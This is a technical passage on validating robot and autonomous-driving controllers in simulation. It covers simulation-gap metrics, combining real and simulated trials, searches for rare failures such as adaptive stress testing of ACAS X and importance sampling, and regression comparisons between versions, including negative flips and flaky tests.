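Testers can check a simulator in parts, as Li and colleagues did with the recorded arm commands and as Waymo does when it compares simulated and real braking on a closed course. They can also swap one part and keep the rest fixed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes replacing the reconstructed images in AlpaSim with generated ones while keeping the same traffic, physics and starting positions, so any systematic change in the controller's driving comes from the images.

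But realistic parts do not guarantee a realistic result, so the most direct test is to run the same controllers in the simulator and in the world and compare their scores. The difference is the simulation gap. Researchers usually summarise it in one of three ways:

- The error in level is the difference between simulated and real success rates, in percentage points.
- Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line, even if all the simulated rates are too low.
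- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced, measures how costly the mistakes in ranking are.

To calculate the MMRV, each controller is given a score equal to the largest real difference in success rate between it and any controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. A controller in no wrongly ordered pair scores zero. The MMRV is the average of these scores. Suppose three controllers really succeed in 60%, 62% and 90% of trials. A simulator that swaps the first two gets an MMRV of (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.013. One that swaps the last two gets (0 + 0.28 + 0.28)/3, or about 0.19. An ordinary rank correlation would treat the two mistakes as equal.

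Google DeepMind carried out one of the largest comparisons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data so that it could predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show during a given sequence of arm movements. The controller used the generated images to choose its next movements, the model generated the images that would follow, and this cycle repeated for eight seconds. People then watched each video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

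The team used a video model to predict how eight versions of a controller would perform on five tasks, then checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds, then rebuilt these scenes on real tables. For the best controller, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86.

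The video model predicted two unsafe behaviours that the team then reproduced on the real robot with props. In one generated scene, the controller was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. A video model can therefore reveal real hazards before anyone gets hurt, but two confirmed examples are not enough to estimate how many it would miss. The team also reports errors in the generated video, such as an object that appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one.

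Several smaller studies made similar comparisons using other simulators. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses a learned world model, *WorldComposer* (2026) uses generated scenes that resemble real ones, and *DREAM* (2026) uses reconstructed scenes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three physics-based simulators, including SIMPLER. All the tasks in the table below involve robots handling objects.

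| Study | What it compared | Agreement on success | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 versions, 5 tasks, over 1,600 real trials | Strong correlation | Simulated rates too low |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | 4 controllers, 4 tasks | Strong correlation | Slightly too high |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 controllers, 3 tasks | r = 0.91 | Small |
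| *DREAM* | 3 controllers, 2 tasks | r = 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 controllers, 9 tasks, 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials | Average rank correlation 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70 | Not the focus |
| Peng and colleagues | 3 controllers, 4 settings; each controller had 30 simulated and 30 real trials per setting | r = 0.91 | Not the focus |

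These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect when comparing two successive versions of a controller. Most of the studies compare different controllers, some much better than others, and differences that large show up in any reasonable simulator. Li and colleagues warn that when the real success rates are close together, small differences that may only be noise can change r drastically. The DeepMind study is more relevant because it compared versions of a single controller.

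The weakest figures in the table come from the study that tested simulators built by other people. SIMPLER, which correlated strongly with reality in its own tests over about 1,500 trials, came last, with an average correlation of 0.40. These numbers are coarse because the study used only five controllers, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. A simulator's accuracy also depended heavily on what the researchers changed. VLA-Arena ranked the five controllers perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but its rank correlation with reality was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. A simulator validated for one kind of change may therefore be useless for another.

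Briefly training the controllers on data from REALM, the best of the three simulators, raised its rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. This is awkward for a release test, because the controller tested in the simulator then has different weights from the one the developers want to release.

Simulation seems to predict safety less well than task success. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, the rate at which controllers broke safety rules in simulation was almost uncorrelated with the rate on the real robot (r = 0.09). The same kinds of unsafe behaviour did appear in both settings. For example, one controller knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot. Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment itself. Each controller had 30 trials in each setting, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for a true rate of 20%. A human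 operator also scored the real trials, while software scored the simulated ones. Still, a team that validated this simulator on task success alone would have trusted its safety results far too much.

World models tend to show robots succeeding even when they would fail, because their training videos mostly show successes. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model showed a clean lift. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the older world models' predicted success rates followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, so a controller that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The paper's new model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

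Training a world model on more failures only partly corrects its optimism. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), this training reduced optimism by 12.4 points but also lowered the model's predictions of success for actions that do succeed. A world model can also predict the right success rate but the wrong failures, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares the stage at which a controller fails in the world model and in the reference environment. In one case, the controller fails in the reference environment while placing an object, but in the world model while carrying it. A developer who relied on that model would try to fix the carrying instead of the placing.

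### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If developers know how far a simulator is off, they can correct for it. They run n trials in the real world and repeat each one in the simulator under matching conditions. They then run a much larger number, N, in the simulator only. Let Y be the real result of a paired trial, S its simulated result, and S′ the result of a simulation-only trial. The estimate of real performance is

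average of (Y − βS) over the n pairs + β × average of S′ over the N extra trials

With β = 1, this is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The first term is then simply the average error of the simulator, and the second is the simulated success rate that it corrects. The method of control variates chooses β to make the estimate as precise as possible:

β = N/(N + n) × Cov(S, Y)/Var(S)

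The variance of the estimate is then

Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across paired trials. Without simulation the variance would be Var(Y)/n, so the factor in brackets is the gain.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts at a task (80%), and in 35 of the 50 matching simulations (70%). The real and simulated robots both succeed in 34 cases and both fail in nine. Only the real robot succeeds in six cases, and only the simulated robot succeeds in one. In another 1,000 simulated trials, the robot succeeds 72% of the time.

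With β = 1, the estimate is 80% − 70% + 72% = 82%. Its standard error is 5.3 points, only slightly lower than the 5.7 points from the 50 real trials alone. Cov(S, Y) is 0.12 and Var(S) is 0.21, so the best β is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 81.1% with a standard error of 4.4 points. Without a simulator, the developers would need about 84 real trials to get the same precision, so the thousand simulated trials replace about 34 real ones.

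Simulation improves an estimate of real behaviour more when simulated and real results are closely correlated. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how close a car gets to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives with simulated counterparts and 781 additional simulations. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. The same precision would have taken 807 real drives without simulation. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by less than half a percent.

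Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found a similar pattern with a robot arm and 60 paired trials. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation was 0.72 and by over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation saved no trials. These correlations compare simulated and real results on individual attempts by one controller, while those in the table above compare results across controllers. A simulator can be excellent at telling good controllers from bad ones and still be unable to predict which of a given controller's attempts will fail. Badithela and colleagues improved the match by using the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, and by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

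The correction is also valid for only one version of the controller. A new version may depend on something the simulator gets wrong that did not affect the old version. The old paired trials would then give the wrong correction, so the developers need real trials of the new version before they can use the formula.

Rare failures are a more serious limit. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and leaves the extremes to other tests. Suppose a controller fails in a way that occurs once in 1,000 real trials and never in the simulator. There is a 95% chance that the failure will not occur in 50 real trials either. All the results would then agree, and the formula would give a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Badithela and colleagues avoid this false precision by calculating intervals that are valid for any number of trials, but those intervals would stay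 wide however many simulations the developers added.

### Right ranking, missing behaviour

Suppose an old version of a robotaxi fails on 30 of every 1,000 trips and a new one fails on 12. In two of the 12, the new version brakes hard because it mistakes steam from a manhole for a solid object, which the old version never did. A simulator that does not model steam, but can reproduce all the other failures, will estimate failure rates of 3% and 1%. It ranks the versions correctly and underestimates the new one's failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it will not reveal the steam regression however many trips are simulated.

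The same applies to hardware changes. The delivery robot stopped closer to obstacles after a supplier corrected its distance sensor, but a simulator that still modelled the old sensor would show no change.

In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a humanoid robot to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance, changing one thing per version and testing each version in simulation and on the robot. One controller performed excellently in simulation, but with it the real robot trembled, veered and fell. The software that exported the trained network had written wrong settings into the accompanying file, which tells the robot, among other things, how stiff its joints should be. During training, the simulator randomly varies such physical properties to make the controller robust, and some of these random values had ended up in the file. More simulation of the network could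 not have found the fault, because the network itself was fine and the fault arose during export. Shehata fixed this with a program that checks the exported file, and the later versions ran stably.

The same project shows that an unmodelled cause can also reverse a ranking. The third version scored lower in simulation than the second, 35.4 against 40.3, but danced better on the robot. Real robots estimate their own position with errors that drift over time, and only the third version had trained with simulated drift. A developer who chose by score would have kept the worse version, although the scores are not quite comparable because drift made the third version's training harder.

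Putting real parts into the loop can include causes that nobody thought to model. Beck and colleagues placed a Toyota RAV4 on rollers that let it steer, fed openpilot with images from CARLA, and used the car's measured speed and steering to update its position in the virtual world. The real car responded very differently from CARLA's model of a car with the same controller and scenes. Such tests cannot run faster than real time, and they cover only the parts that are physically there. In this setup the images went straight into the software and the radar was off, so a faulty camera or radar would have gone unnoticed.

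## Searching a simulator for rare failures

Even if a simulator can reproduce a failure, testers may never see it because it is rare. Suppose a controller fails in one of every million randomly chosen scenarios. A million runs will produce one failure on average, but they have a 37% chance of producing none. To estimate the failure rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, testers need about 30 failures, or about 30 million runs. Almost all of that computing time goes to ordinary situations that the controller handles well.

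Testers can search for rare failures more effectively by choosing scenarios deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most probable failure (adaptive stress testing), and estimating the overall probability of failure (importance sampling). All three methods need only the controller's inputs and outputs, so they also work on neural networks.

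### Falsification

Falsification looks for any scenario in which the controller breaks a requirement. Testers first define a scenario space: the quantities that the search may vary and the range of each, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast they walk. They then turn the requirement into a score. If a moving car must stay at least half a metre from pedestrians, a suitable score is

score = the smallest value of d(t) − 0.5 during the run

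where d(t) is the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres while the car is moving. A negative score means that the car broke the requirement. If the car comes within 4 metres of the pedestrian in one run and within 0.7 metres in another, both runs are passes, but their scores are 3.5 and 0.2. The search therefore continues with scenarios similar to the second.

An optimisation algorithm can search for failures automatically. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the scenarios with the lowest safety scores, mixes their values, makes small random changes and simulates the new scenarios. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several alternatives, including reinforcement learning and surrogate models, which are approximations that take little compute and predict which scenarios are worth simulating.

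Using scores to guide the search works well only if near misses lie close to failures. If the controller's software crashes at one particular combination of values and runs normally at all others, the scores don't indicate where that combination is, and the search has little advantage over random testing.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification also tends to converge on a single failure. That failure may be useless, since a search that controls the other traffic can always make an oncoming car swerve into the controller's lane at the last moment. *ScenePilot* (2026) argues that many methods still maximise crashes without controlling whether the crashes are informative or even physically possible.

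### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, dealt with far-fetched failures by making the search pay for improbable events. A second agent controls the controller's surroundings, such as the wind or the other traffic. In each state s it chooses a disturbance x, which has probability p(x | s) in a model of the real environment. The agent receives:

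- log p(x | s) at every step before the end of the run
- a fixed reward R if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent's reward is highest for the failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances. A collision that needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each contributes 3 × ln 0.1, or −6.9, to the reward. One that needs a single event with a probability of 0.0001 contributes −9.2, so the first collision scores higher. R has to be large enough that even an improbable failure scores higher than no failure. Once the agent has found a failure, it can increase its reward by finding a more probable one, but not a more severe one, because a scratch and a fatal crash count the same.

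Lee and colleagues used a tree search as the agent. It treats a run as a sequence of branching choices, mostly follows the branches with the best rewards so far, and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. Once a run leaves the explored part of the tree, the search finishes it with random choices. The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state because it only chooses the seed of the random-number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so developers can replay any failure it finds.

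### Stress-testing ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration created it to replace an older system, TCAS. During development, Lee and colleagues searched prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search agent varied how the pilots flew, using a statistical model built from radar data. The simulated pilots followed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

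The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. These are not collision rates, because the starting positions already made a near collision likely and the agent then steered towards one. In a comparison with two aircraft and equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

The most useful find involved three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same vertical instruction and flew towards each other without separating in height. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS, which suggests that the search finds failures that matter to engineers. Less useful results included pilots manoeuvring hard against the instruction before obeying it, which real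 pilots hardly ever do, and aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these sudden climbs and dives even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic. Such errors matter because the search relies on the model's probabilities to find the most likely failure.

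Another search compared ACAS X with TCAS to find encounters that ACAS X handled worse. Two simulators, one for each system, ran in parallel with the same seeds. The agent received a reward for a near collision under ACAS X and a penalty for one under TCAS. The search returned the ten highest-reward paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in total. In 28 of them, ACAS X had a near collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 near collisions under TCAS.

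One cause was that ACAS X deliberately warns later than TCAS to spare pilots unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time when the aircraft are climbing or descending fast. These 28 cases are regressions from TCAS, although ACAS X is safer on average. In ordinary simulation of the same two versions, near collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X across 75 million encounters and 54% less likely on another set. The counts of 28 and 39 also favour ACAS X, but they cannot replace that evidence, because the 28 paths came from only ten starting positions and the search chose them for being bad.

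### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate efficiently, testers can draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the controller fails in x and 0 if it does not. After n runs drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

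Each failure counts in proportion to how much more common its scenario is in reality than in the test.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the controller then collides 1% of the time. If it has no other failures, its failure rate is one in a million. Testers run 10,000 simulations and put a sharp cut-in into half of them. The controller collides in about 50 of these 5,000 runs. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

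50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 50 million runs to match it.

The estimate is right on average only if q is above zero for every scenario that can occur in reality and in which the controller can fail. The test above meets this condition, since half of its runs are ordinary, but developers usually run such a test only once, and a single result can still mislead. Suppose the controller also fails in three of every million runs without a cut-in, for a reason nobody suspected. The true rate is then four in a million. The 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 1.5% chance of including such a failure, so the testers will almost always report one in a million, with the same small standard error. If the failure does appear, its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

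### Faster driving tests

The weights are harder to control on a long drive, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor, P/q, for every decision by every surrounding vehicle. If the test changes many of these decisions, the products vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) solves this problem by changing very few decisions. All surrounding vehicles drive as in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments the most critical one may make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre.

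Training this network was difficult because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues trained it only on the critical moments, skipping more than 99% of the time steps. They also found that the resulting test underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from traffic generated by its own latest behaviour, so they kept the behaviour that generated the training data fixed.

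In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives, the trained traffic reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 940.

To check the estimates, they ran 234 million ordinary tests, in which the car crashed at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. In 3.15 million tests with the trained traffic, it crashed about 20,000 times as often, but after reweighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The results for different types of crash, for severity and for near misses also agreed. This is a strong check because it compares the shortcut with the full calculation it replaces, but it can't detect small errors. The ordinary tests must have contained only about 37 crashes,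 so an error of 20% could have gone unnoticed.

The team then drove a real car with the open-source driving system Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary testing would take 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. Nobody can check that ratio in the same way, because running millions of tests with a real car is impractical.

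The trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000-fold, which is promising for developers who want to test every release. But if a new version fails in situations that the trained traffic rarely creates, tests using that traffic could miss those failures, as the half-and-half test missed the unsuspected one.

### Calculating the critical cases

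Testers can sometimes work out where a controller is most likely to fail without running a search. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) did this for four open-source driving systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the driving software of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They concentrated on the moment when a waiting car starts to move.

In their merging test, a car has to give way to traffic on a main road with a limit of 80 km/h. Let T be the time the car needs to reach the merge, v the speed of an approaching vehicle and B(v) the distance that vehicle needs to stop. In the worst case, the car can merge safely only if the vehicle's distance x from the merge satisfies

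x ≥ v × T + B(v)

Suppose Apollo is 6.1 metres from the merge and moving at 5 m/s, which leaves it just enough room to stop. It could reach the merge in about 1.1 seconds. The other vehicle covers about 25 metres in that time and needs another 59.5 metres to stop, so the critical distance is 84.1 metres. A second condition ensures that Apollo has room to stop behind any vehicle beyond the merge.

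Li and colleagues then tested distances around these critical values, with smaller steps wherever a system switched from waiting to going. They designed the tests so that a safe response always existed, even if it was only to wait. A failure therefore indicated a fault in the driving system rather than an impossible situation, which is a clear advantage over searches that only cause crashes.

Apollo's results show how narrow a dangerous region can be. It had eight accidents in 1,002 merging tests, all when it started from a standstill with the other vehicle 90 metres away. At 85 metres it waited, and at 95 metres it either waited or merged safely. The accidents happened only when the next vehicle beyond the merge was also at least 90 metres away, although the extra room should have made merging easier. Random tests would rarely include this combination.

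Across all four systems, Li and colleagues found 3,962 defects in 14,506 tests.

| Manoeuvre | Tests | Defects | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 17% | Accidents |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% | 667 software failures, 403 accidents, 212 blocked roads |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% | Mostly stopping in the junction or sharing it with another vehicle; 221 accidents |
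| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% | Entering on red, stopping in the junction or leaving it too late |

These shares don't measure how often the systems would fail on the road, because the tests clustered around the hardest cases. The systems were also open-source versions, and companies may test their own software more thoroughly. But the defects are real in the tested software, and a developer could reproduce and fix each of them.

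They could be reproduced partly because the team had removed randomness from the systems, for example by fixing the order in which Autoware's modules ran. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to systems that rely more on trained networks and found safety problems in all four. CARLA could produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran each test five times. In one merging test, five runs of a system called InterFuser produced four different outcomes, including a safe merge, safe waiting and a collision. A search that runs each scenario once could easily record such a case as a pass.

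### More realistic searches

Much recent work tries to find dangerous scenarios that could really happen. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies balancing danger and realism as the central problem for both optimisation and generative methods. Generative models trained on recorded traffic produce more realistic scenarios than a search over hand-picked parameters. However, according to *SPHINX* (2026), the designers of these models usually aim for realistic traffic in general, not for the failures of a particular driving system. *ScenePilot* separates two reasons why a scenario can be hard: the physics may leave little room for a safe response, or the driving system may lack the ability to find one. Improving the driving system can fix only the second.

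### Whether a failure exists and how likely it is

A failure found by falsification proves that the controller can fail in the simulator and, if the simulator is accurate in the relevant respects, on the road. This justifies looking for a fix, but it doesn't show how often the controller fails. The share of searches that find a failure doesn't measure this either, because it also depends on how good the search is.

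A search that finds no failures proves even less. Lee and colleagues point out that when a search ends without a near collision, testers cannot tell whether there was none to find or the search missed it. They also cannot apply the rule of three to these runs, because the search did not draw them at random from real use.

Adaptive stress testing can also show that one failure is more probable than another, if the probability model is right. It does not give the total probability of failure, and the most probable single path can distract from the main risk. Suppose one kind of collision can happen in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁹, while another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The search will rank the first higher, although the second kind is 1,000 times as likely overall.

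Importance sampling supports a claim about the total failure rate, but only for the conditions described by P. In the cut-in example, if sharp cut-ins are twice as common in a new city, the failure rate there is also twice as high. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can also meet the other two goals, finding individual failures and showing which are most likely. Estimating the failure rate or ranking failures by likelihood requires a credible probability for every scenario. Developers may have one for common traffic manoeuvres, but they are unlikely to have one for a tornado or an elephant on the road.

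### Failures outside the search

All these methods need a scenario space and a definition of failure before they start, and they can miss failures that either one leaves out. Feng and colleagues mention a common scheme that divides driving scenarios into six layers, but their tests focus on two of them, road geometry and moving objects, so a controller that fails in fog could pass every test. The ACAS X searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always follow instructions after a fixed delay, so they could not find a near collision caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignores the system.

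The definition of failure matters just as much. In 903 tests at yield signs, Apollo had no accidents, but Li and colleagues also checked whether cars stopped in the junction or shared it with another vehicle, and Apollo broke these rules in 500 tests. Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes, even when it had plenty of room. Li and colleagues reported this excessive caution but did not count it as a defect. Similarly, a car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nothing, so a search that scores only distance to other road users would count this as a success.

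More computing power cannot fill these gaps, because a faster search still covers the same space and applies the same score. Engineers in the industry seem aware of the problem. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large carmaker which questions about testing self-driving systems mattered most. One of the two top-rated questions was how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. They then selected 17 relevant studies from a pool of 1,389 papers. Sixteen proposed ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one addressed completeness.

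## Comparing a new version with the old one

A search for failures needs a definition of failure, and nobody has a complete one for driving. Developers who test an update can partly avoid this problem, because they already know how the old version behaves. They run both versions through the same scenarios and look at the ones where the results differ. Software engineers call this regression testing. If the new version stops two metres closer to a crossing than the old one, an engineer can decide whether that is acceptable without first writing down everything good driving requires.

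A comparison also cancels some of the simulator's errors. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, both versions benefit, and the difference between them may still be about right. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, or one that the simulator can't reproduce.

### Paired runs

Testers fix a list of scenarios and a random seed for each one. The seed determines the random parts of the simulation, such as sensor noise and the moment when another driver pulls out. Both versions then run every scenario with the same seed, and a program sorts the results into better, worse and neutral.

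Testers compare scores as well as passes and failures, since the new version can pass a test with a much smaller safety margin than the old one. They also set a tolerance and treat any difference below it as neutral.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because a scenario that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Let Y be 1 if a version succeeds in a scenario and 0 if it fails. Over n scenarios, the variance of the difference between the two success rates is

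[Var(Y_new) + Var(Y_old) − 2 × Cov(Y_new, Y_old)] / n

If each version ran on its own random set of scenarios, the covariance would be zero and the last term would disappear.

Suppose the old version succeeds in 950 of 1,000 scenarios. The new version fails in 12 of those 950 and succeeds in two where the old one failed, so it succeeds in 940 and the success rate drops by one percentage point. If each version had run on a separate set of 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of that drop would also be about one point, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Because both versions ran on the same scenarios, their outcomes have a covariance of 0.045, which reduces the standard error to 0.37 points. Without pairing, each version would need about 7,500 scenarios to reach the same precision.

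McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 14 scenarios where the outcomes differ. If the update had no overall effect, either version would be equally likely to do better in each of these scenarios, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time.

Running both versions with the same random seed does not guarantee the same conditions in a closed-loop simulation. Once the two versions act differently, the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order, which changes the traffic for reasons unrelated to the update. Testers can prevent much of this by giving each simulated road user its own sequence of random numbers.

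### Negative flips

An update can change many results without changing the average. In this example, both versions succeed in 950 of 1,000 scenarios:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 920 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |

The two versions have different outcomes in 60 scenarios, but their success rates are equal, and McNemar's test detects no difference because the gains and losses balance. In 30 of those scenarios, the old version succeeded and the new one failed. These are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all scenarios, here 3%. For two versions that both succeed 95% of the time, the rate can be anywhere from zero to 5%.

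Yan and colleagues introduced this measure for image classifiers in 2021. Later work, including *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studies how to train a new model to make fewer errors on cases the old one got right.

The rate doesn't show whether the lost scenarios have anything in common, so testers also need to sort them by situation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scenarios are left turns across traffic, and the new version loses 11 of these and gains none. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time. If testers check 40 kinds of situation, the chance of finding at least one such split by accident rises to at most 4%. The split is still fairly convincing, provided they chose the groups before they saw the results.

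In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found large gains and losses hidden by an unchanged average. They studied a simulated two-armed robot that has to insert a peg into a hole. Its controller consists of four trained modules, labelled reach, grasp, lift and place, which run one at a time. They trained four versions of each module from different random seeds, swapped one module at a time, and ran every combination from the same 100 starting positions.

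The effect of swapping the reach module ranged from a 55-point gain in success rate to a 59-point loss, but the average over all the swaps was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.90). One reach module completed the whole task alone in 88% of attempts, while no other module of any kind managed more than 32%. The success rate rose when a swap introduced this module and fell when a swap removed it. The gains and losses cancelled almost exactly partly because the experiment tried every swap in both directions, whereas a developer makes an update in only one. Still, the result shows that the average effect of many updates can be a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

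The size of a change in behaviour is also a poor guide to its importance. Qin and colleagues measured how much each reach module's actions differed from those of the other three. The best module ranked third of four in this measure of difference, and the module that differed most succeeded in only 3% of attempts. Ranking updates by how differently they act could therefore lead engineers to investigate the wrong ones.

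### When identical runs give different results

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so a negative flip reflects a real difference between the new model and the old one. But in a driving simulator, a flip may be due to chance variation in a single run.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran identical scenarios in two open-source simulators. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In CARLA, 43.6% of the benchmark scenarios were flaky, compared with only three of 1,000 in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. The driving system in CARLA used camera images, while the one in MetaDrive was a small network with simulated lidar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

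A seed can control deliberate randomness, such as a simulated lidar's occasional loss of weak reflections. Randomness from the underlying software is harder to control. CARLA uses a game engine that carries out many calculations in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. The control loop then feeds any small difference into the next observation. Runs of the same CARLA scenario varied considerably within the first ten seconds. This variation does not always change the test result, because a car that takes two slightly different paths through the same red light fails both times. But the requirement that the car must not hit other vehicles was among the requirements most affected.

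Results can also vary for reasons other than the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose results can vary with message delays and with the time its neural network takes to respond. It also describes a lift controller that behaves differently on identical runs in a perfectly repeatable simulator, because the controller uses a random search to find good decisions.

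Flaky tests make a pass mark unreliable. Suppose a version must succeed in 950 of 1,000 scenarios. One candidate always succeeds in 900 of them and succeeds 45% of the time in each of the other 100. Its true average is 94.5%, so it should fail. But it has about an 18% chance of passing on one attempt, and a 64% chance of passing at least once in five. A pass mark therefore needs a rule about reruns.

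Flaky tests also produce false flips. Suppose a version always succeeds in 900 scenarios and succeeds half the time in each of the other 100, for an average of 95%. If testers run it twice, about 25 scenarios will go from success to failure and about 25 from failure to success. Most of the 30 losses and 30 gains in the table above could come from this effect. Testers can guard against this by first comparing the old version with itself to find out how many flips occur without any update.

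Testers can then rerun the lost scenarios. Running each version 20 more times on 30 lost scenarios takes 1,200 runs, fewer than the 2,000 in the original comparison. They should leave the original run out of the count, because they chose these scenarios based on its result. The reruns identify real losses among the flips, but they can't find losses that the original comparison missed. If the new version has started to fail one time in ten in some scenario, a single paired run has a 90% chance of missing it.

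Whether to repeat scenarios or add new ones depends on the question. If testers run each of n scenarios k times, the variance of the average difference is roughly

(σ_s² + σ_r²/k) / n

where σ_s² measures how much the true effect of the update varies between scenarios and σ_r² measures the variation between runs of the same scenario. Repeats reduce only the second term, while extra scenarios reduce both. For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios give the better estimate of the average, but only repeats can establish whether the new version has become worse in a particular one.

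Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and that its dataset excludes them. Removing them is reasonable for training a test-selection tool but risky for comparing releases, because a flaky scenario is often one where the controller barely succeeds, and a slightly worse version may fail there first.

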